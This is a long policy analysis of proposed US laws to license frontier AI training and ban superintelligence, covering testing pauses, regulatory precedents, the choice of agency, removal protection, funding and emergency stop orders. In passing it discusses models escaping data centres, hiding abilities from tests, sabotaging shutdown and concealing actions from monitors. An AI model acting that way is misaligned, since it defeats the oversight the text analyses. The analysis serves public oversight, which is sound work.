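S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, creates no application for the government to approve or refuse, so neither side has to prove that a model is safe. The U.S. Senate text would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up the testing programme, but it sets no separate start date for the developer's duty to take part. If the secretary were late, a company with a finished model would be legally bound to join a programme that did not exist. A court would probably excuse the company and allow the release, because the company could hardly be fined for the government's delay. The bill should say when the duty begins.

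The Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act, which Assemblymember Clyde Vanel introduced in the New York State Assembly in 2023, is closer to a true licensing law. It would require a state licence for "high-risk" advanced AI systems, ban some systems outright, and create an advisory council. New York has not enacted it. The bill classifies systems by the harm they could do and sets no compute threshold, so a small system could need a licence while a large one did not. A state licence is also a weak control on training, because a company can train in another state and serve New York customers over the internet.

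### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Drug regulation shows how an agency can supervise development in stages. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files a plan with the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. The first trial usually involves a few dozen people, and later ones may involve thousands. To sell the drug, the company must show that it is safe and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. The FDA aims to decide on most new kinds of drug within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six months for priority drugs. The application fee is more than $4 million, which is small compared with the cost of the trials.

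An AI agency could copy the gradual increase in exposure used in drug trials by approving a tenth of the planned compute at a time. It should not copy the 30-day rule for starting, because a model that escapes during training could harm people who have never heard of the experiment. A drug trial that goes wrong harms its participants, and doctors can stop giving the drug.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design once, and each plane then needs only a check that it matches the design. A completely new type usually takes five to nine years to certify. Approving a design once suits AI in one respect, because every copy of a set of weights is identical and the licensing agency would not need to examine each one.

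Modified designs are riskier. In March 2017, about five years after Boeing applied, the FAA approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to a design from the 1960s. Boeing employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. The new version had flight-control software that could push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the plane for 20 months. An AI developer that adds reinforcement learning to an approved model could also make a dangerous change that looks minor. The agency should therefore examine what the modified model can do, even if most of its weights are almost unchanged.

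The NRC can license a nuclear reactor in one or two steps. In the two-step process, it grants a construction permit based on a preliminary design, then decides on an operating licence when the plant is nearly finished. By then the owner may have spent billions of dollars. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, which cost roughly $6 billion, got its construction permit in 1973 and its full operating licence in 1989, but it never sold commercial power because state and county officials would not accept any evacuation plan.

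The one-step process was a response to such cases. Under it, the NRC settles the safety questions before construction and issues a combined licence to build and operate. Before the owner loads fuel, the NRC checks that the plant meets acceptance criteria set in the licence. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a combined licence for two new reactors in March 2008 and got it in February 2012. The reactor company NuScale said it spent more than $500 million applying to certify its small reactor, and the certification took about six years.

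A one-step licence would not work for frontier AI, because the weights that make up the final design do not exist before training. Approval to train and approval to release must therefore be separate decisions, and investors must accept that the agency may forbid the release of a model that cost $139 million to train. The agency can reduce this risk by setting acceptance criteria, meaning the tests and pass marks, before training, so that the company at least knows what the finished model will have to do. The agency would still need the power to add a test if training revealed a new danger.

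Review times are a more serious problem. A four-year review is tolerable for a reactor that will run for 60 years, but a leading AI model may be out of date within a year. If the AI agency were as slow as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licensing would amount to a moratorium on everything above the threshold. Some supporters of the ban would welcome a moratorium, but it would give companies a strong reason to train abroad or hide their work, and it would weaken the argument that the law bans only superintelligence.

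### When a licensed run approaches the ban

The licensing office would enforce the ban mostly through the conditions it attached to ordinary licences. Larkspur, the hypothetical developer from the 2024 permit example, is licensed for a run of 10^26 operations with ten pauses for testing. At the seventh pause, its model passes the warning level. The licence requires Larkspur to stop the run at once, without waiting for an order, keep a copy of the weights on isolated machines, and tell the agency within 24 hours.

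Agency examiners then test the copy themselves, with more inference compute than Larkspur used. If they find a flaw in the original test, training resumes. If the model is dangerous but not prohibited, the agency can require Larkspur to go back to the weights saved at the sixth pause and change its methods. If the examiners conclude that the model is in the prohibited class, training cannot continue under any conditions. The agency ends the approval, and the weights remain sealed until officials decide whether to destroy them. Larkspur has to show throughout that it may resume, so the machines stay off if the agency is slow to decide.

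At that point, however, Larkspur may already have broken the law, because the ban bill, as Reason reads it, forbids possessing even a precursor system. A company that expected prosecution for a positive result would have reason to test as little as possible. Congress should protect a licensed developer that follows its testing schedule, stops promptly and reports the result. The protection should end if the company resumes training or hides evidence.

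False alarms would be common even with good tests. If each test wrongly gave a warning 2% of the time, a run with ten pauses would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. With 40 licensed runs a year, the agency would have to investigate about seven because of false alarms. Leaving 30,000 chips idle during a two-week investigation would cost about $20 million. The office would therefore need enough examiners to work on several cases at once, or companies would press it to raise the threshold for a warning.

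Missed warnings are worse. If a test detects a prohibited model 70% of the time, running it three times would catch the model at least once about 97% of the time, provided the attempts are independent. They may not be, because a model that has learned to hide an ability from that kind of test may pass all three. The agency would gain more from using different methods, such as examining the model's internal activity or briefly training it to do its best, than from repeating one test.

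### The effect on smaller companies

Critics argue that licensing protects large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than newcomers. The industry's support for regulation, including Altman's request for licences in 2023, adds to the suspicion. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Trump's resistance to greater oversight put him at odds with Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

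The objection is partly right, but how strong it is depends on the threshold. If preparing an application costs $20 million, it would add about 14% to the cost of a run of 10^26 operations. A run of 10^25 operations costs only about $14 million, so the application would more than double the cost. The ban bill's threshold would therefore hurt start-ups much more than the threshold in S. 2938, which few small companies can afford to reach anyway.

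Drug regulation gives mixed evidence on whether licensing discourages innovation. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after Congress tightened the law in 1962, and he blamed most of the fall on the new requirements. Other researchers pointed out that introductions also fell in countries that had not changed their laws. Small firms still discover many new drugs, though they often sell them to larger companies that can pay for the final trials and manage the FDA approval process. Licensing may therefore concentrate ownership of finished products while still allowing small firms to develop new ideas.

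The initial pause could help incumbents more than the licences would. Companies might be able to keep selling the advanced models they had already trained, while nobody could lawfully build a rival until the pause ended. The bill's ban on precursor systems might take those models off the market, but then the pause would be far more disruptive than its sponsors suggest. A permanent ban on superintelligence would hurt incumbents by taking away the most valuable product they hope to build, so the ban as a whole is unlikely to be a scheme to protect them.

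Congress could lighten the burden on small companies without letting them skip the safety tests. The FDA waives the fee for a small company's first drug application, and an AI agency could do the same and provide a shared, secure testing site. Exempting small companies from the ban itself would be a mistake, because a system's danger doesn't depend on how many people its developer employs. S. 2938 doesn't exempt universities, small firms or open-source projects, and its definition of deployment expressly includes an open-source release.

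### Military and national laboratory projects

The summary by Sanders and Casar applies the ban to any "person or entity", but a court might not read that phrase to include the armed forces. The Supreme Court presumes that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, and it applied that presumption in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" is broader, but if Congress wants to stop the Pentagon from building a superintelligence, it should name federal agencies in the definition.

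Even a ban limited to private persons would obstruct many government projects, because they rely on contractors. Private organisations run Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, two of the main nuclear weapons laboratories, for the Department of Energy, and private companies supply most of the government's advanced AI. But contractors would argue that they were carrying out lawful federal instructions, and an agency could try to do the most sensitive work with its own employees.

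Congress has dealt with government weapons in two ways. The Atomic Energy Act bans private nuclear weapons but lets the government make them if the president expressly consents at least once a year. The biological weapons statute, 18 U.S.C. 175, makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, stockpile or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, punishable by up to life in prison, and has no exception for the armed forces. Congress passed it in 1990 to carry out a treaty under which the United States had given up all such weapons.

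The biological weapons statute is the better model for a ban that is justified by the danger of losing control, because a superintelligence that escaped from Los Alamos would be no safer than one that escaped from a company. The Atomic Energy Act would be the better model if the main danger were misuse by private owners and the government could be trusted to keep the system secure.

The federal ban on biological weapons, 18 U.S.C. 175, allows work for "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes", an exception that would be dangerous for Congress to copy. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat, which officials maintained was defensive. Researchers can test a model germ bomb with harmless material, but a superintelligence built for defensive research would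 have the same abilities as one built for attack, so the ban should apply whatever the purpose.

Defence officials would reply that an adversary might build superintelligence first, and that they could not prepare for a system they were forbidden to study. Congress could let them study less capable systems and exempt classified work from civilian licensing, while keeping the ban in force. The Navy's nuclear reactors are a partial precedent, because they do not need licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although it advises on their designs. Inspectors with security clearances could check the military's training runs and report to the congressional intelligence and armed services committees. Congress could also forbid spending on superintelligence in its annual budget laws. A president might claim that a ban interfered with the commander in chief's powers, but would find it harder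 to pay for a large secret project without lawful funds.

S. 2938 applies to systems meant "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", so it might not cover a model that a government laboratory built only for its own use.

### Conditions for ending the ban

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls the ban permanent, which in practice means until Congress repeals it. Some advocates want conditions for ending a ban. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would last until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can build such systems safely and keep them under control, and until the public strongly supports building them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would postpone superintelligence until developers have adequate safeguards,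 which MIRI expects could take decades.

These conditions are reasonable as political aims but too vague for a statute. A court could not tell whether 70% or 95% agreement was a broad consensus, or which scientists counted. If only researchers at AI companies voted, most might have a financial interest in the answer. Congress could ask the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to report on whether a specific method of control works, and require the agency to publish the strongest evidence against it. Public support is harder to measure, because poll results change with the wording of the question. A vote in Congress is also a crude measure of public support, but voters can remove the members who cast it.

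Congress could probably let the agency lift the ban after making findings specified in the statute. Under the Constitution, only Congress can make laws, but it may give an agency discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's decisions. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied this test and upheld, by six votes to three, a programme under which the Federal Communications Commission collects money from telephone companies to subsidise service, without a fixed limit on the amount. The majority found that Congress had given enough guidance about the programme's purpose and limits. It also accepted that a private company helps to run the programme, because the commission makes the final decisions. An AI agency could similarly rely on outside scientists as long as it made the decision itself.

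The delegation would be lawful, but not necessarily wise. A single administrator could lift the ban after an election, on findings written to suit a president who wanted to win a race with China. Courts would review the findings, but a judge faced with conflicting evidence about an unfamiliar technology might well defer to the agency's scientists.

Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot let the agency decide while keeping a veto for the House or the Senate alone. The attorney general had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, to stay in the country, and the House used a clause in the immigration law to cancel that decision. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. It struck out the veto but left the attorney general's power in place. If a court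 did the same to a superintelligence statute, the agency could lift the ban without any check from Congress.

A joint resolution avoids the problem because both chambers pass it and the president can sign or veto it. The statute would also have to settle whether Congress votes to approve the agency's decision to end the ban or to disapprove it. If the decision took effect unless Congress disapproved, a president who wanted to end the ban could veto the disapproval, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to keep the ban. If the decision took effect only after Congress approved it, as S. 2938 requires for a new definition of an advanced system, the ban would stay in force if Congress did nothing. To keep a few senators from blocking the agency's proposal indefinitely, Congress could guarantee a prompt vote on it and still not let the agency end the ban by itself.

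## Choosing the agency: Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security or a new regulator

A licensing agency would have to examine unreleased models, keep their weights secret and order rich companies to stop development. S. 5616 would give this work to the Department of Commerce, S. 2938 to the Department of Energy, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Department of Homeland Security. The 2023 framework and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would each create a new body.

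### What the work requires

The agency needs technical staff who can find dangerous abilities that a developer has missed. Some of them need security clearances, because a good test for nuclear or biological weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge. Others need experience inspecting private premises and checking a company's records against what is in the building. The agency should have no duty to promote the AI industry, and it should be able to start work quickly, especially if development stays paused until it does. It must also be able to refuse a license that the president or a powerful company wants it to grant.

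To estimate roughly how many examiners this would take, suppose the agency supervises 40 training runs a year, each with ten pauses for testing, and an examiner works 44 weeks a year.

| Task | Number a year | Work on each | Examiner-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application to train | 40 | 5 examiners for 8 weeks | 1,600 |
| Application to release | 40 | 5 examiners for 8 weeks | 1,600 |
| Test report from a pause | 400 | 2 examiners for 1 week | 800 |
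| False alarm | 7 | 10 examiners for 2 weeks | 140 |

The total is 4,140 examiner-weeks, or about 94 examiners. At $400,000 each, including benefits and offices, they would cost about $38 million a year. Computing for the agency's own tests would add about $56 million if the agency spent 1% of the cost of each $139 million run. The estimate leaves out lawyers, data centre inspectors and investigators looking for secret training runs, so the real budget would be well over $90 million.

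The four options have different strengths:

| | Commerce | Energy | Homeland Security | New regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Small AI testing centre | Thousands of scientists at the laboratories | Cybersecurity specialists | None until it hires or borrows them |
| Security clearances | Some staff | Many staff and secure sites | Many staff | None at first |
| Inspection experience | Exporters and their customers | Nuclear sites and materials | Chemical plants, until 2023 | Only what transferred staff bring |
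| Duty to promote AI | Yes | Yes, and it builds AI | No | Only if Congress adds one |
| Start-up | 180 days under S. 5616 | 90 days under S. 2938 | Department already exists | From three months to several years |

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging private companies to build reactors and deciding whether those reactors were safe. These duties soon came into conflict. In June 1956 the commission's own committee of reactor experts advised that not enough was yet known to be sure that Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, could run without endangering the public. The commission kept the report from the public and granted a construction permit that August. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but no one was injured.

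By the early 1970s some of the AEC's safety researchers were testifying that their managers had ignored doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974. It gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research, weapons and the development of nuclear power to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

The split did not immediately change how the regulators thought, since most of the NRC's staff came from the AEC. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work. Other critics argue that a regulator with no stake in an industry's success will reject too many applications. They point out that no reactor whose owner first applied after the NRC opened produced commercial power until 2023. High construction costs and slower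 growth in electricity demand explain part of that gap, but the objection has some merit. An AI statute could address it by giving the agency enough examiners and making it publish its delays, without adding a duty to promote AI, which would recreate the AEC's conflict of interest.

### Commerce

The government's main AI testing office is already in Commerce. It opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff have used voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, which is close to what a licensing examiner would do.

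The centre is far too small to license anyone. Congress gave it $10 million in the last budget, out of $1.85 billion for its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The think tank IFP put the centre's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund, and estimated that even a limited version of it would need $26 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

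The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader and its independence. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, leaving the head of NIST in charge, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An administration can rearrange the centre like this partly because no statute defines its job. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, which the House Science Committee approved in June according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), would put the centre into law.

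S. 5616 would have created a stronger office in the same department. Commerce would have had 180 days to open it under a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay, about half of the 94 examiners in the estimate. Eight other agencies, including the National Security Agency, would each have had to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The bill authorised $50 million, a little over a third of the cost of one training run of 10^26 operations.

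The under secretary could prohibit the release of a model, but the company could then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who could "confirm or change" the decision as the secretary considered appropriate. The final decision would therefore belong to an official whose job includes helping American companies sell their products. According to the House Science Committee (2026), NIST's mission is "to promote U.S. innovation". In August 2025 Commerce also negotiated a government stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. A department that wants American AI and chip companies to prosper would find it hard to stop their most valuable projects.

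Commerce's other asset is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of advanced chips. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal year 2026. It handles tens of thousands of licence applications a year and has its own investigators, so it has more experience of refusing permission than the testing centre does. Commerce has used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models, according to Representative Ted Lieu. But these powers cover transfers abroad or to foreigners, so they don't let the bureau stop an American company from training a model at home with American staff.

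If Congress needed a regulator within six months, Commerce would be a reasonable choice because the people who test models and the people who track chips already work there. But its duty to promote industry makes it a poor choice for enforcing a ban permanently.

### Energy

The Department of Energy has by far the most scientific staff. Its 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in Congress's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a bill that expired without passing. The laboratories also run some of the country's largest computers. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, has staff with the necessary security clearances and has already worked with Anthropic to test whether its models reveal nuclear secrets. Los Alamos trains international nuclear inspectors,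 whose experience of checking sensitive sites without stealing their secrets would also be useful in AI data centres.

S. 2938 would use these strengths for classified testing, which would let examiners use real weapons information but make the results hard for outsiders to check. Senator Richard Blumenthal promised that the programme would inform the public, in a statement quoted by FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, but the U.S. Senate text requires reports only to participating companies and Congress. The bill also authorises no money, so the department would have to take the first examiners from other work or wait for Congress to fund them. The department's role might be temporary, since the secretary's plan for permanent oversight may recommend a new agency.

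The main objection to choosing the Department of Energy is its own AI work. The 2024 bill would have given it $2.4 billion a year for five years to develop "best-in-class" AI models, among other things, and to evaluate AI risks, including systems that deceive their operators or act autonomously against human intentions. The same secretary would have been building advanced models and warning Congress about them. The bill failed, but a presidential order of November 2025 put the department in charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and it has signed agreements with leading AI companies to help. It has also offered federal land for AI data centres. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026), and the department's laboratories are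 obvious candidates for some of it.

The Department of Energy inherited the promotional half of the AEC, which Congress separated from licensing in 1974. S. 2938 would bring testing and promotion back together for AI. Combining them matters less while the department only tests models and reports its findings. If it could also refuse licences, it might have to refuse one to a company that was helping it meet a presidential deadline.

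A defender of the Department of Energy would answer that nobody can regulate frontier AI without building some of it, and that the best examiners will want access to large computers and interesting research. This is a good reason to use the department's laboratories as testing contractors. The licensing decision could then go to an agency with no models of its own.

### Homeland Security

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous AI systems after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Companies would also report certain incidents to the department and preserve evidence for its investigators. The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers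 introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything could therefore fall outside the department's authority.

Homeland Security has no duty to promote AI, which gives it a clear advantage over Commerce and Energy. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is used to responding to cyberattacks on private companies at any hour. If a model escaped, CISA would probably be the federal agency best prepared to help contain it.

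But CISA has lost many of the people it would need. According to MeriTalk, it has roughly 2,400 staff, nearly 1,000 fewer than in January 2025, and the administration proposed cutting its budget by another $707 million in fiscal year 2027. The White House budget office accused it of focusing on censorship. An agency can thus lose resources because of a dispute about a different part of its work, whether or not the accusation is fair.

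The Department of Homeland Security's record as an inspector is mixed. In 2007 it began regulating security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack. Companies had to submit security plans for approval, much as AI developers would. By late 2011 the department had received thousands of plans but, according to an internal memo, had given none final approval. The programme improved later, but Congress let its legal authority expire in July 2023, and inspections stopped. An AI regulator with too few trained inspectors could develop a similar backlog, and a ban that depended on inspections would fail if the legal authority for them expired.

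Homeland Security is therefore better suited to emergency response than to licensing. It could carry out a stop order based on another agency's technical findings, provided the statute made clear which agency decides whether a system is dangerous.

### A new regulator

The 2023 framework called for an independent oversight body with strong conflict-of-interest rules. Sanders and Casar chose a cabinet-level agency with an advisory board of experts. The agency's secretary could argue with the Secretary of Commerce as an equal but would take orders from the president, so the agency would be less independent than the body proposed in 2023.

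The main advantage of a new agency is that it would regulate only AI and have no competing programme to protect, whereas Homeland Security officials have to divide their time between AI, borders and disasters. Congress could also write the agency's pay scale and hiring rules for people who would otherwise work at frontier laboratories, as the 2024 model act tried to do. Over decades, a permanent ban will need officials who remember why the rules exist and how companies have evaded them.

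The disadvantage of a new regulator is a slow start. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took 30 months to issue its main mortgage rules. It also spent its first six months without a director because of a fight in the Senate, and during that time it couldn't use its full powers over companies such as payday lenders. An AI statute that gave every power to a Senate-confirmed head would have the same weakness, so it should name an acting official who can exercise those powers from the start.

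Other agencies have started much faster. The NRC opened in January 1975, about three months after Congress created it, because the AEC's licensing staff transferred with their files and rules. The Transportation Security Administration hired more than 40,000 airport screeners in its first year, although screeners need weeks of training rather than the years an AI examiner needs. These cases suggest that Congress should build an AI regulator from existing offices. CAISI's testers, some of the export bureau's chip specialists and a group of scientists from the weapons laboratories could move on the first day, while the agency hired permanent staff. They would bring some of their old departments' habits, as the AEC's staff did, but waiting two years for examiners would be worse.

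The ban bill's advisory board could help correct those habits if Congress made its advice public. After the AEC suppressed its expert committee's report on Fermi 1, Congress made the committee permanent by statute in 1957 and required publication of its safety reports. Congress went further in 1988 when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject that board's formal recommendations about safety at nuclear weapons sites. Roll Call describes the ban bill's board only as a source of scientific and technical advice. The bill should also require the regulator to respond publicly to that advice before approving a model.

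### Can Congress protect the regulator from the president?

For most of the last century, Congress could give an agency's leaders removal protection, meaning that the president could fire them only for a reason listed in the statute, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). It held that President Franklin Roosevelt had acted unlawfully when he fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving one of the listed reasons, because in its view the commission's work was mostly like that of a legislature or a court.

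The Supreme Court later narrowed this rule in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), holding that Congress could not protect the CFPB's single director from removal. Five justices thought it especially dangerous to give one person that much executive power without the president's supervision. Commissions with several members still seemed safe, so a drafter in 2023 could reasonably have expected a five-member AI commission to be independent.

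That is probably no longer true. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the FTC's removal protection and overrule whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. President Trump had fired two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it at will. An AI licensing agency would do much the same work as the FTC, which makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court.

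The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of commissions at will. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that the decision upset more than a century of law and left too many questions open. One is whether the president can also directly fire officials appointed by an agency head, such as a chief licensing examiner.

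On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's distinct history. Congress can't use that exception for AI because, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the opinion bars Congress from giving the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

*Slaughter* therefore takes away the main advantage of an independent commission over a cabinet department. But the Congressional Research Service lists tools that Congress still has, including Senate confirmation, quorum rules (a minimum number of members who must take part) and a requirement for more than a bare majority. Suppose an AI commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to grant a licence. The president could fire the two members from the other party for voting no, but the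 remaining three couldn't grant the licence until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

This protection is far from complete because a willing Senate could confirm a friendly replacement within weeks. The same voting rule could block stop orders. The National Labor Relations Board lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after Trump fired one of its members, and could not decide cases. An AI commission in that position could not halt a runaway training run, so one designated official should be able to issue a stop order even without a quorum.

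*Slaughter* may also allow an advisory board whose members are protected from removal. The majority accepted that an agency with no executive power need not come under the president's removal power. A board that only studied models and published advice might qualify, and its members could then criticise a licence without risking their jobs. It would probably not qualify if Congress gave it a veto over licences.

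The ban depends less on these devices than licensing does, because Congress would write the ban into the statute. But an administration could still decline to enforce it, or decide that a particular system fell outside the definition of superintelligence.

### Paying for the agency

An administration or a congressional committee can also weaken a regulator by cutting its budget. S. 5616 authorised $50 million, but Congress would have had to provide the money through a separate appropriation, normally every year.

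Congress can fund an agency without a yearly vote. The CFPB draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit set by statute. Payday lenders argued that this violated the constitutional rule that the government may spend money only under an appropriation made by law. In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for which the agency may spend it. An AI statute could therefore give its regulator permanent funding from fees, the Treasury or both.

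Companies could afford the fees. Spread over 40 training runs, the estimated cost of examiners and tests would be about $2.3 million a run, less than 2% of the cost of a run of 10^26 operations. But if the number of licensed runs dropped from 40 to ten, fee income would fall by three-quarters, while the search for secret training runs would cost as much as before and might matter more. Congress should pay for that search from the Treasury and use fees only for licensing.

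An agency's leaders can decline to request or spend permanent funding. In February 2025 the acting head of the CFPB, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter. Later that year Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half. An AI statute could require the Treasury to transfer a fixed amount every quarter without a request, but a hostile administrator could still leave the money unspent.

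## Emergency powers to halt training and seize hardware

If a model starts copying itself out of a data centre, officials can't wait for a licence hearing. They need a stop order, under which a company must halt training or use of a system at once and gets a hearing afterwards. The statute must specify who can issue the order, on what evidence and against whom, as well as what it requires, how long it lasts and who has to confirm it.

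### Halting, sealing, copying and seizing

When a training run is halted, the developer keeps its machines and can resume from the last saved copy of the weights, so it mostly loses time. With 30,000 chips at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, each idle day costs $1.44 million.

Sealing leaves the machines and weights in place but keeps everyone out. Officials might cut the network cables, lock the server rooms and encrypt the weights with a key split between the company and the agency, so that neither can open the file alone. Copying the weights lets examiners test them but creates a second place from which they could be stolen, so examiners should work on isolated machines at the company's site when possible.

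Seizing means that the government takes possession, which is easy with a model's weights. A trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, fit on one two-terabyte drive. Hardware is much harder to move. If each server holds eight chips and weighs 130 kilograms, 30,000 chips fill 3,750 servers weighing nearly 500 tonnes. Officials would usually do better to seal the hardware in place and remove it only if they can't trust the owner to leave the seals alone.

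A stop order should also bind anyone with practical control over the machines, which may include several companies. A developer often rents computing from a cloud provider, which may lease its building from a data centre company and its chips from an investor. The developer can stop the job cleanly and save the weights. If it refuses, the cloud provider can cut off its access, and the data centre company can switch off the power, though a power cut would lose any work since the last save. The investor can do little to stop a run, but it owns the chips, so the government would have to deal with it before keeping them. The order should protect a cloud provider that obeys from being sued by its customer.

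### The model act's emergency clauses

The 2024 model act has the broadest emergency powers of the proposals. According to Mowshowitz, the president could respond to a national security risk from AI by declaring an emergency of up to a year, which only Congress could extend. The agency could then suspend permits, demand safety precautions and stop work on frontier systems. The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), a hostile opinion piece, quotes clauses that would let the agency "seize, sequester, or encrypt model weights", keep named people away from frontier hardware, and impose a general moratorium. Chilson wrote in Reason that officials could also destroy hardware and software and post guards to remove people from buildings.

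The agency's administrator could act before the president did. Chilson said the administrator could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months. Green-Lowe, whose organisation wrote the act, replied that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Green-Lowe's figure is probably more reliable, but two months is most of the time needed for a training run of 10^26 operations on 30,000 chips, and far longer than a president needs to review an emergency.

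The drafting also has two problems. A clause in the rulemaking section preserves emergency powers "granted by Section 11", but Mowshowitz's outline puts appeals in section 11 and emergencies in section 16. A catch-all clause allows any other action that is consistent with the statute and that the administrator considers necessary against an imminent major security risk. This would help in an unforeseen emergency, but it gives courts few standards for reviewing an order.

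Mowshowitz dislikes states of emergency because a government that can break the ordinary rules in an emergency has a reason to invent one. He still supports this emergency power, because without it a president facing an imminent catastrophe would have to ask Congress for a new law. A reader of his essay wondered whether the government would instead fire missiles at the data centre and argue about the legality later. That possibility is a good reason to provide a lawful and less destructive method in advance.

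### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is much narrower. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents would include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million in economic damage would also count.

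The secretary could order any action proportionate to the incident, including stopping the system's output, cutting off users and shutting it down. The company would then have to preserve the weights and logs, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed the order. Officials would check that it had, on site if necessary. The bill doesn't let the government seize anything.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), a statement from the bill's sponsors, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text allows the power to be used only after an incident, which need not involve harm, since concealment from a monitor is enough. A secretary who learned that a company was about to switch on a dangerous system would have to wait for such an incident.

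The bill is even less useful against a training run. Training does not appear in the listed actions, and the bill's tests for revenue and outside customers would exclude a laboratory building a superintelligence for its own use. Its threshold of $100 million in computing equals about 7 × 10^25 operations at the price assumed here, so a run might be nearly finished before reaching it. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* also describes the power as applying to deployed models.

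The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face prompted calls for the bill to pass, yet the bill might not have covered it. The bill excludes from covered incidents anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and officials shouldn't have to settle that question during an attack. Congress could fix this by excluding only tests that stay contained.

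### The FRONTIER Act's stop order

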